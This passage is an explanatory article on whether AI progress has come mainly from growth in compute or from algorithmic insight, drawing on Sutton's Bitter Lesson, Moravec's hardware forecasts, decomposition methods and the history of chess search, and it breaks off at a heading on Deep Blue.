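# Brute-force computation and algorithmic insight as sources of AI progress

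## What is being compared, and why the shares are hard to assign

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved for two broad reasons. They run on far more computation than they used to, and people have found better methods for turning computation into results. Both have contributed to progress from the early chess programs to today's language models, which produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement each explains, partly because they count different things and count them in different orders.

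According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year in recent years. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year.

### Compute, brute force and insight

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and researchers measure its compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Most of the figures are for training, the process that sets the adjustable numbers from examples. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best prospects, so the natural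 unit for its compute is the position.

Brute force means solving a problem by trying, or learning from, very many cases with a simple general method, so that the result depends mainly on compute. An algorithmic insight is an idea that gets the same result from less compute, or a result that no feasible amount of compute would have given before. For example, one can always find a name in a printed directory by reading from the first entry, but with a million names this can take a million looks. Because the names are in alphabetical order, one can instead open the directory in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes at most twenty looks. Most real systems mix the two. A large neural network that learns from much of the internet is brute force by this definition, yet its design took many insights.

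Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same test result with half the compute. That factor of two is an efficiency multiplier, which much of the literature calls a compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is actual compute times the efficiency multiplier, so a laboratory with ten times its old compute and a method four times as efficient has forty times its old effective compute. Multipliers can become very large within a few years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

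Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a residual. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, they estimate how much improvement came from growth in compute and attribute the rest to algorithms, much as economists attribute to technology whatever growth labour and capital leave unexplained. Any other improvement that the compute figures miss is therefore counted as algorithmic progress, and the main example is better training data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, argued in February 2026 that most of the measured progress might come from data, which would make "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer. One of Ho's examples is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, an efficiency multiplier of thirty or more, but this was possible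 only because BERT had already been trained, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train it.

### Three meanings of "hardware"

People who credit hardware with progress in AI may mean that a dollar buys more chip performance, that developers spend more, or that each system uses more compute, whatever the reason. These three quantities have grown at very different rates.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. The cost of training a leading model is growing much faster, at 3.5-fold a year. The compute used to train a leading language model has risen fivefold a year since 2020.

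These figures cover somewhat different years, but they are consistent, since 1.49 times 3.5 is about 5.2. When factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share of the growth can be measured as its fraction of the total logarithm. By this measure, better value in chips accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute and bigger budgets for the other three quarters. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth in training compute to spending.

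One can also split the growth in compute by physical source. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs became 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, these account for a little over a quarter, about two fifths and about a third of the growth, respectively. Longer training runs count towards compute even though they are not hardware progress in any ordinary sense.

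When comparing results from different fields, it matters what "hardware" means. Chess comparisons typically run a program on a faster machine with the same thinking time, so the word means better chips. In statistics on AI models, it tends to mean compute per system, which has grown largely because of higher spending. Compute can therefore account for a large share of progress in language models even if chip technology accounts for a modest one.

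### Performance as a curve

For any one method, performance normally rises with compute, and over a wide range each tenfold increase buys a similar step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many different tests on a single scale of capability, treats the relation as a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

P = b + k · log₁₀ C

Here P is performance, C is compute, k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds to performance, and b sets the height of the line.

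The simplest improvement raises b and leaves k unchanged. The new line is parallel to the old one, shifted upwards (more performance from the same compute) or, equivalently, to the left (the same performance from less compute). Suppose the old method gains 100 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the new one always scores 100 points higher with the same compute. The new method then needs a tenth of the compute to reach any given score, so a single multiplier of 10 fully describes the improvement.

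An improvement can also raise k, the slope. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 100 points with the old method and 200 with the new one, and the two lines cross at a million operations. At a hundred million operations, the old method is 200 points above the crossing. The new method reaches that score with ten million, so the multiplier is 10. At ten billion operations, the old method is 400 points above the crossing, and the new one matches it with a hundred million, so the multiplier is 100. Below the crossing the new method is worse, and a researcher who tried it on a small budget might well drop it. If the old slope is k, the new slope is k′, and the lines cross at C₀, the multiplier at old-method compute C is (C/C₀) raised to the power 1 − k/k′. When k′ is larger than k, the multiplier grows without limit as C increases.

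When an improvement depends on scale in this way, the multiplier is a function of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report such improvements in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They define the multiplier at compute C as the value f(C) for which the new method needs only C/f(C) to perform as well as the old method with C. They also point out that the multiplier depends on the reference algorithm, the old method used for comparison. If a laboratory adopts the steeper method from the example above, has no further ideas, and buys ten times more compute every few years, its multiplier rises tenfold each time relative to the old method but stays at 1 relative to the method it already uses. Both figures are correct, so a rate of algorithmic progress is hard to interpret without knowing the reference algorithm.

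Sometimes an algorithmic advance can't be expressed as a compute multiplier, because the older method levels off and no amount of extra compute would make it match the newer one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that algorithmic advances can enable qualitatively new capabilities as well as save compute. Compute savings are a poor measure of an advance that makes something possible for the first time.

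### Two programs on two machines

Chess is a convenient example because playing strength has a standard measure, the Elo rating. Arpad Elo devised it for human players, and it predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player rated d points higher than the opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200, and 91%, or odds of about ten to one, for 400. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a program rated 2000 is not "twice as strong" as one rated 1000.

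Suppose somebody runs an old and a new chess program on both an old and a new computer. The ratings here are invented.

| | Old machine | New machine | Gain from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1000 | 1300 | 300 |
| New program | 1500 | 2000 | 500 |
| Gain from the program | 500 | 700 | |

Going from the old program on the old machine to the new program on the new machine gains 1000 points. The machine's share of that gain can correctly be calculated as either 30% or 50%, depending on which change is counted first. If the machine is counted first, it accounts for 300 points and the program for the other 700. If the program is counted first, each accounts for 500.

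The two accounts differ over 200 points that appear only when the new program runs on the new machine (1000 − 300 − 500). The new program has the steeper line, so it gains more from the same increase in speed. If the lines had been parallel, the new program would have reached 1800 on the new machine, and the machine's share would have been 300 of the 800 points gained, or 37.5%, in either order. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates the extreme case with a cup of instant coffee. Neither the powder nor the water makes coffee alone, so the whole cup is credited to whichever is added last.

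A popular remedy is to average over the orders. This gives the machine 40% and the program 60%, splitting the 200 joint points equally between them. The result is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953 as a rule for dividing gains among the players in a cooperative game. With more factors, the Shapley value averages over every possible order and divides each interaction equally among the factors involved, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) sets out. Bank analysts face the same problem when they explain why two runs of a forecast differ, the subject of *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), and climate modellers face it when they switch factors on and off in a simulation. In AI, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) to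 divide credit among compute, data and algorithms, and Ho and colleagues later did the same for language models.

Averaged shares always sum to the whole, and, as *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) notes, a factor that never changes the result gets nothing. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) makes the general point that theory gives no reason to prefer one order over another. But the machine's 40% is still a convention, because nothing about chess requires assigning it exactly half of the joint points. One could equally report 300 for the machine, 500 for the program and 200 for the pair. The machine's share also depends on the endpoints. If a still newer machine repeated the same increase in speed, and both programs kept gaining at their own rates, they would reach 1600 and 2500, and the machine's averaged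 share would rise from 40% to 53% without any change in either program.

Efficiency multipliers don't remove the difficulty, because they depend on the rating at which the programs are compared. If the new machine is a thousand times faster than the old one, and each program's rating rises by its own fixed amount with every tenfold increase in speed, the new program needs a thousandth of the old program's compute to play at a rating of 1000 and a ten-millionth to play at 2000. The larger figure also rests on a guess that the old program would keep improving on a machine ten million times faster than the new one.

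When the factors interact, neither has a single correct share of the gain. Narrower questions do have definite answers. The new program would lose 500 points if it went back to the old machine, and replacing it with the old program on the new machine would lose 700. Those losses add up to 1200, more than the entire gain, because each includes the 200 joint points.

This assumes that all four ratings in the table are known. Usually only two are, those for the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one, which is why some people have run old chess engines on new computers and new engines on old ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their data on language models, where better algorithms and larger scale arrived together. Averaging does not solve this problem. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* warns that a Shapley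 calculation on statistical data can give credit to an input that has no effect, merely because it moves together with one that does.

### What forecasts need to know

Forecasters want to know what happens if one input stops growing, but they can't work that out from an average share. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two toy models, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Capability equals A × T in the first model and min(A, T) × T in the second, where better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If T is fixed at 100 and research raises A from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the product model gives capabilities of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The minimum model gives 1,000 and 10,000, then stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. The two models agree exactly until A overtakes T, so researchers can't tell them apart using data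 from before that point.

That matters if AI systems take over AI research, which would multiply research effort without adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer the minimum model as an extreme case, and they think its limit might be avoidable. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because compute kept growing, and a lasting compute shortage would give them reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

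Compute growth could also slow because training runs are approaching a practical limit on their length. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that leading language models will reach that length by around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would need to make up the difference with more chips to sustain that growth. Research can keep delivering gains through a slowdown if new methods mostly shift the curve, but if they mostly steepen it, part of what looks like algorithmic progress would slow along with compute. Gundlach and colleagues raise the latter possibility for slowdowns caused by energy limits, chip shortages or regulation.

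The evidence on these questions includes the long record of chess and Go programs, engines that people have run on both old and new computers, mathematical solvers, and textbook algorithms. For neural networks, it includes statistics on published models, experiments that train models with old and new methods side by side, automated searches for better algorithms, and data from AI laboratories on how much compute their research takes.

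## The argument that faster hardware makes brute force enough

If compute keeps growing, a method that can absorb more of it should eventually overtake a cleverer method that can't. The best-known version of this argument comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on seventy years of AI research. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The argument runs as follows:

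1. Compute gets exponentially cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
2. General methods keep improving as compute grows. Sutton names two: search, which tries out possible courses of action, and learning, which adjusts a program from examples or experience.
3. Knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use general methods.
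4. In the long run, therefore, general methods win by a large margin.

Sutton's evidence is historical. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat attempts to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

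The hand-built method performs better with little compute but eventually stops improving much, while the general method starts out worse and keeps improving as compute grows. Researchers who plan around the compute they have today see only the range where the hand-built method leads. Sutton adds that the two approaches need not conflict, but time spent on one takes time away from the other, and people become attached to the one they chose.

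### Whether compute keeps getting cheaper

Sutton starts from a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. In *A Better Lesson*, written six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that this trend was already failing. He reported that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. He also considered power a limit, since a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts and a human brain needs 20. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on Sutton's essay, also expected a slowdown, but guessed that specialised chips and stacking circuits in three dimensions might still bring a millionfold gain in compute per dollar over the next few decades.

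Brooks's twenty-year figure has proved too pessimistic, at least for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which means it doubles about every 21 months. Compute has become abundant, as Sutton said it would, but more because of bigger budgets than cheaper chips. Spending can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for decades, and if that growth slows, the argument will depend on chip prices again.

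### Moravec's forecast

Sutton gave no dates, but two decades earlier the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) had used similar reasoning to estimate one in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Moravec began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand its function unusually well. It makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the same work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which suggests 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec extrapolated the historical fall in computing costs and concluded that machines priced at around $1,000 would reach that level in the 2020s.

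The forecast assumed that hardware had always determined how fast AI progressed. By Moravec's account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, yet the typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS, mainly because research groups had little money and bought ever cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Moravec also noticed the shift from hand-built methods to learning that Sutton later made famous. Programs for reading printed letters used hand-built detectors for parts of letter shapes when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and learned from examples once computers had passed 100 MIPS.

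Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. People now use the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which computers are fast enough but nobody knows the right algorithms.

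The estimate for the brain was rough. Anders Sandberg, responding to the article in the same journal, got a figure a hundred times higher by counting signals between groups of neurons. But if computing power doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a hundredfold error moves the predicted date by less than seven years.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) raised a more serious problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. If progress depends on the speed of each researcher's computer, why not dismiss most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers? Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each and the cost of computing halves every year, so that each has 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the same budget pays for ten researchers with far more powerful machines, they reach that level in year 14. Moravec doubted,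 however, that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson pointed out that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. Moravec conceded a good deal in his answer, because if the number of researchers matters, fast hardware is necessary for AI but not enough.

Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Progress in chess, image analysis and speech recognition had tracked computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by it. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on those to track hardware. Language models have since weakened this objection, because they acquire a great deal of knowledge by training on text, and training takes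 compute.

### Yudkowsky's attack on hardware-based dates

The most sweeping criticism comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined dialogue with several generations of forecasters. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that its arrival depends on how much compute exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute AGI would require at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be forecast by extending a graph. The brain shows roughly how much compute one design needed, but evolution produced that design by methods that engineers have no reason to copy. Yudkowsky draws an analogy with energy use. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year computers could first draw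 20 watts.

In the dialogue, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers were expected to match an earlier, lower estimate of the brain's computing power. This is unfair to Moravec, who recalls predicting in the 1980s that a $10,000 computer would have the necessary power by about 2020 or 2030. That forecast was fairly accurate. Prices fell more slowly than the 1998 article projected, but an AI boom that uses enormous amounts of compute did begin in roughly the period Moravec named. But one good forecast doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound, and Yudkowsky objects to the reasoning.

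Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra allowed for algorithmic progress by assuming that the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to earlier years. It seemed to imply that methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and that 2006 methods could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional in 2016. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only just learning to train neural networks with several layers.

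These back-tests are thought experiments; nobody in the dialogue runs the old methods. But they expose a weakness in assuming a constant halving time, which treats every advance as a parallel shift of the curve. If the older methods level off below professional Go, no multiple of AlphaGo's compute would get them to that level.

Defenders of hardware-based forecasts can reply that knowledge partly follows compute. Researchers look for methods that suit the machines they have, and faster machines let them test more ideas. Compute has also grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers, so its growth may be a fair guide to the growth of knowledge too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by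 how long they take a person. Since time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its future compute, systems would reach month-long tasks, at 80% reliability, seven years later than the past trend suggests. But the model's assumption rules out any acceleration driven by software alone, a possibility that McCarthy or Yudkowsky would want to leave open.

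### One idea against a faster machine

Chess gives a precise example of how much one idea can change the hardware a task requires. If each player's turn counts as one move and every position allows 35 legal moves, about the average for chess, then looking one move ahead means examining 35 positions, and looking two moves ahead means examining 35 × 35 = 1,225. Looking eight moves ahead, four by each player, means examining 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion. This growth is called combinatorial explosion. Looking one move further in the same time requires a machine 35 times as fast, which takes about ten years to achieve if speed doubles every two years.

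The program scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards. On its own turns it assumes the move with the highest score, and on the opponent's turns the move with the lowest.

Alpha-beta pruning gets exactly the same answer from far fewer positions. Suppose the program has fully examined one move and found that it will come out a pawn ahead even against the best reply. It then turns to a second move, and the first reply it examines wins the program's queen. The second move is already worse than the first, whatever the other 34 replies are, so the program skips them and everything that could follow from them. It does this throughout the tree by keeping two numbers, alpha and beta. Alpha is the best score the program can already guarantee for itself, and beta is the lowest score the opponent can already hold it to. The program abandons a position as soon as these numbers show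 that the position's value can't affect the choice of move.

How much pruning saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves, and in the worst order it saves nothing. If the reply that wins the queen comes last, for example, the program has already looked at the other 34.

With moves searched in the best order, the program checks only the final positions it needs to prove two things. To show that it can get at least a certain score, it needs one good move of its own at each turn but must check every reply. Over eight moves, that means 35 options at four turns and one at the other four, or 35⁴ (about 1.5 million) final positions. To show that it can't get a higher score, it must check all of its own moves but needs only one good reply to each, which takes another 35⁴. The two sets share one position, so the total is 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million.

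| Moves ahead | Full search | Ideal pruning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | about 600 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | about 21,000 |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3.0 million | about 750,000 |
| 10 | 2.76 quadrillion | 105 million | about 26 million |

Hardware would have to double in speed between 19 and 20 times to match the gain from pruning at eight moves, which would take nearly forty years at one doubling every two years. The gain also grows with search depth. With ideal pruning, a machine 35 times as fast can search two moves deeper instead of one, so depth increases twice as fast with the logarithm of compute. Pruning is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, and its efficiency multiplier grows roughly as the square root of the compute that a full search would use.

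Real programs fall short of the ideal, because a program that could always identify the best move to try first would hardly need to search. They come closer to it with rules of thumb, such as searching captures early. These rules are hand-built chess knowledge, and they make the search more effective.

Sutton's leading example of brute force is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* calls its alpha-beta search relatively simple. By Moravec's figures, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead fourteen moves on average. At 35 moves per position, searching that deep without pruning would have taken about 650,000 years per turn.

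Most successful brute force depends on an earlier insight in this way. In statistics, the equivalent of pruning can be as simple as changing the order of loops. John Wentworth's *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a program that learned word translations by counting how often each English word appeared alongside each French one in paired sentences. It checked all 900 million possible word pairs against each of 100,000 sentence pairs, which takes 90 trillion steps. A supercomputer could have run that version, but it wasn't needed. Going through the sentences and counting only the pairs present takes about 10 million steps, nine million times fewer.

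Wentworth thinks people largely misread Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* when they take it to mean that AI progress comes from applying lots of compute to fairly dumb algorithms. Sutton's text supports Wentworth. Search and learning are themselves families of algorithms, and in the passage on speech recognition Sutton credits massive computation only after "a means was found to put it to good use". Sutton opposes one type of insight, which is building researchers' own understanding of a subject into the program. On this reading, the essay doesn't settle how much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from algorithms. It advises researchers to prefer ideas whose value grows with compute, and alpha-beta pruning is a very good example.

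### Whether built-in knowledge levels off

The distinction between general methods and built-in knowledge is less clear than Sutton's examples suggest. Brooks points to convolutional neural networks, the standard networks for labelling images when he wrote. They apply the same small detectors across the whole picture, so they process an object the same way wherever it appears. People designed this in, and Brooks thinks a network that had to learn it would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Sutton's essay also mentions convolution, but as an example of how little knowledge people build into modern networks.

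Brooks's larger complaint is that learning moves human effort elsewhere. People have to choose the network's structure and collect and label its training images. Even then, one network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake people don't make because they know that stop signs are red. Brooks argues that a fair comparison would count everything an approach uses, including human ingenuity and electricity. The point about labels has become somewhat weaker since 2019, because language models do most of their initial learning by predicting text that nobody labelled for the purpose, although people still had to write that text.

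Nielsen finds the same mixture in Deep Blue, which evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge of chess. AlphaZero, a later program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules and taught itself to play better than any human. That supports Sutton's claim about the long run. But Nielsen guesses that anyone who tried AlphaZero's approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue, and complains that a claim about what works "ultimately" gives no guidance for the next five or ten years.

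Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If that is right, even people who build the largest systems don't expect scaling alone to always be the best strategy.

In some fields, the benefits of built-in knowledge show little sign of levelling off. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid. Cranmer says that standard deep learning is close to hopeless there, but works once researchers build in the symmetries of the problem. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the bitter lesson applies mostly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. This seems right. A plausible reason is that symmetries of physics hold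 exactly, so more data will not improve on them. A program that relies on a roughly true rule of thumb, such as one about rooks in chess, will eventually do worse than one that has learned from enough games.

### Sutton on language models

Language models are the most expensive application of compute to learning so far, and many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build bigger ones, but Sutton does not. In September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they are also a way of putting in human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. Sutton expects them to reach the limits of that data and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another instance of the lesson.

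Patel countered that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice people who start with human knowledge get locked into it and lose to methods that scale better. Patel said on a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected language models to reach AGI first and then build the kind of successors Sutton has in mind.

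So far, developers have mostly followed the route Patel described. Since late 2024 they have used reinforcement learning to train language models further after the models learn to predict text. This works best on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. In the 2025 interview, Sutton said that mathematics is a matter of computation and planning, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world works from experience. Sutton's main criticism was that the models don't keep learning while people use them, and success on mathematical problems doesn't address that.

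*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build the alternative, an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. At a conference that month, Sutton admitted that nobody can yet build his proposed design in full and that AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years, according to *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026). His project is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, though odd for the best-known advocate of computation. The essay is about methods that keep improving with more compute, and such a method could still run on little compute at first.

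### Compute at run time

A chess engine plays better when it has more time to search, and since 2024 the same has been true of language models. A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and a longer chain takes more compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes this pattern in o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, whose accuracy on the American mathematics competition AIME rises linearly with the logarithm of the compute it uses at run time. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord explains that the models learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning, so the new approach also uses more compute in training.

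A straight line on a logarithmic chart can make progress look more impressive than it is, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* finds this misreading common in the excitement over o1 and its successor o3. If ten times the compute adds ten points to a score, adding thirty points takes a thousand times the compute. Chess programs similarly need exponentially more compute to search more moves ahead. Run-time compute also has to be paid for each time a model produces a long chain of reasoning, whereas developers can spread the cost of training over every later use of the model.

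Rising run-time bills don't always mean that developers are using more compute to get better performance. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now take on larger tasks, which would also have cost more if a person had done them. A model that does ten times as much work for ten times the money has become more capable without becoming more dependent on brute force. Run-time compute is replacing skill only when the cost of running a model rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

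*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) qualifies the premise that general methods keep improving with compute. Suppose a model's training never included a chain of reasoning longer than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Some models give better answers as the chain grows to 100,000 tokens, but extending it to a million adds nothing. Tillman thinks o1 and other early reasoning models were like this. Other models keep improving well past the lengths used in training, which he calls compute extrapolation. He believes that AI laboratories began to master it only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some subjects.

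To measure it, Tillman sets a threshold N such that tasks using at most N operations each account for 99% of the training compute. This prevents one unusually long training task from distorting the result. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which further compute stops helping. The slope is the improvement beyond N divided by the improvement the earlier trend predicts. For example, if a model gained ten points with each tenfold increase in compute up to N, the trend predicts another twenty points at a hundred times N. If the model gains only ten, its slope is 0.5.

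An alpha-beta search has no such ceiling in principle, since it can keep searching deeper until the game ends. For a reasoning model, the ceiling depends on the task and on how developers trained the model. Tillman expects high ceilings to come more easily in mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its progress, than in work where progress is hard to recognise. He also expects laboratories to raise both ceiling and slope by managing long chains of reasoning better and by having many copies of a model work together. These algorithmic advances would let developers get useful results from amounts of run-time compute that would be wasted on today's models.

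## What the record of chess and Go programs shows

The mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) set out the choice between brute force and selectivity before any computer could play a full game. A type A program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, while a type B program examines only moves that look worth exploring. The type B program also follows captures, checks and other forcing moves until the position is quiet enough to score.

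Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves per position, looking six moves ahead, three by each player, means scoring about a billion positions. A machine that scored one every microsecond, which Shannon considered very optimistic, would need more than 16 minutes for each turn. It would also stop at exactly six moves, even in the middle of an exchange of queens, when one side seems to be a queen ahead only because the other hasn't yet recaptured. People examine far fewer positions; a chess master in an experiment by Adriaan de Groot considered 44 before choosing a move. Shannon didn't want programs to imitate people, since computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns. Still, he thought being even slightly selective about which moves to examine would help a lot.

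Both types need some chess knowledge to score positions. Shannon's example formula gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move.

The earliest machines could do little brute-force search. According to UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a type A program on the MANIAC-1 computer took 12 minutes to look four moves ahead in a simplified game on a six-by-six board. A type B program on an IBM 704, which had about four times the clock speed, looked equally far ahead on a full board in 8 minutes.

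Type B remained more popular until the 1970s. By then, Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* explains, type A programs had enough processing power and more efficient search algorithms, chiefly alpha-beta pruning, which Shannon did not have. *Computer Chess and Search* recounts a similar change in Cray Blitz, a leading program of the 1980s. Cray Blitz originally discarded some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk of missing something. A faster computer allowed it to search every move and still keep much of its computationally demanding chess knowledge. This history fits Sutton's argument well, except that the switch to brute force also depended on a better algorithm.

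### Belle and the value of looking deeper

Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, dominated computer chess in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It ran on special-purpose hardware, and the Chessprogramming wiki describes it as pure brute force. To measure how much search depth alone added to its strength, Thompson had Belle play copies of itself that searched further ahead.

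In the first experiment, each version played 20 games against a version that looked one move deeper. The three-move version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-move version, which scored 5.5 against the five-move version. By the Elo formula, those results imply leads of about 240 and 170 Elo points for the deeper version. In only 20 games, however, chance could easily make a true lead of 240 points look like 150 or 350. In a second experiment, versions looking four to nine moves ahead all played each other, for a total of 300 games, and each extra move added 217 Elo points on average.

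With pruning, each extra move multiplied the number of positions by about 5.5, close to the square root of 35, the ideal for chess. A gain of 217 points per move therefore corresponds to about 290 points for ten times the compute. The program stayed the same throughout, so none of that gain came from better algorithms.

Prost's *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses Ken Thompson's result to explain why the ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011. Each extra move of search depth multiplies the compute needed, but computers also get exponentially faster, so programs gain depth, and hence rating points, at a steady rate. At Prost's rounded figure of 200 points per move, a gain of 1,700 points takes eight or nine extra moves, or about two million times the compute. Hardware growth can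 account for that increase, since doubling every two years for 45 years multiplies compute by about six million.

But this assumes that every extra move stays worth 200 points, and Ken Thompson found that the gains shrank once Belle's rating passed about 2000. If each program's curve flattens, faster hardware alone would have bent the line downwards, so better programs must have helped to keep it straight.

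### Deep Blue

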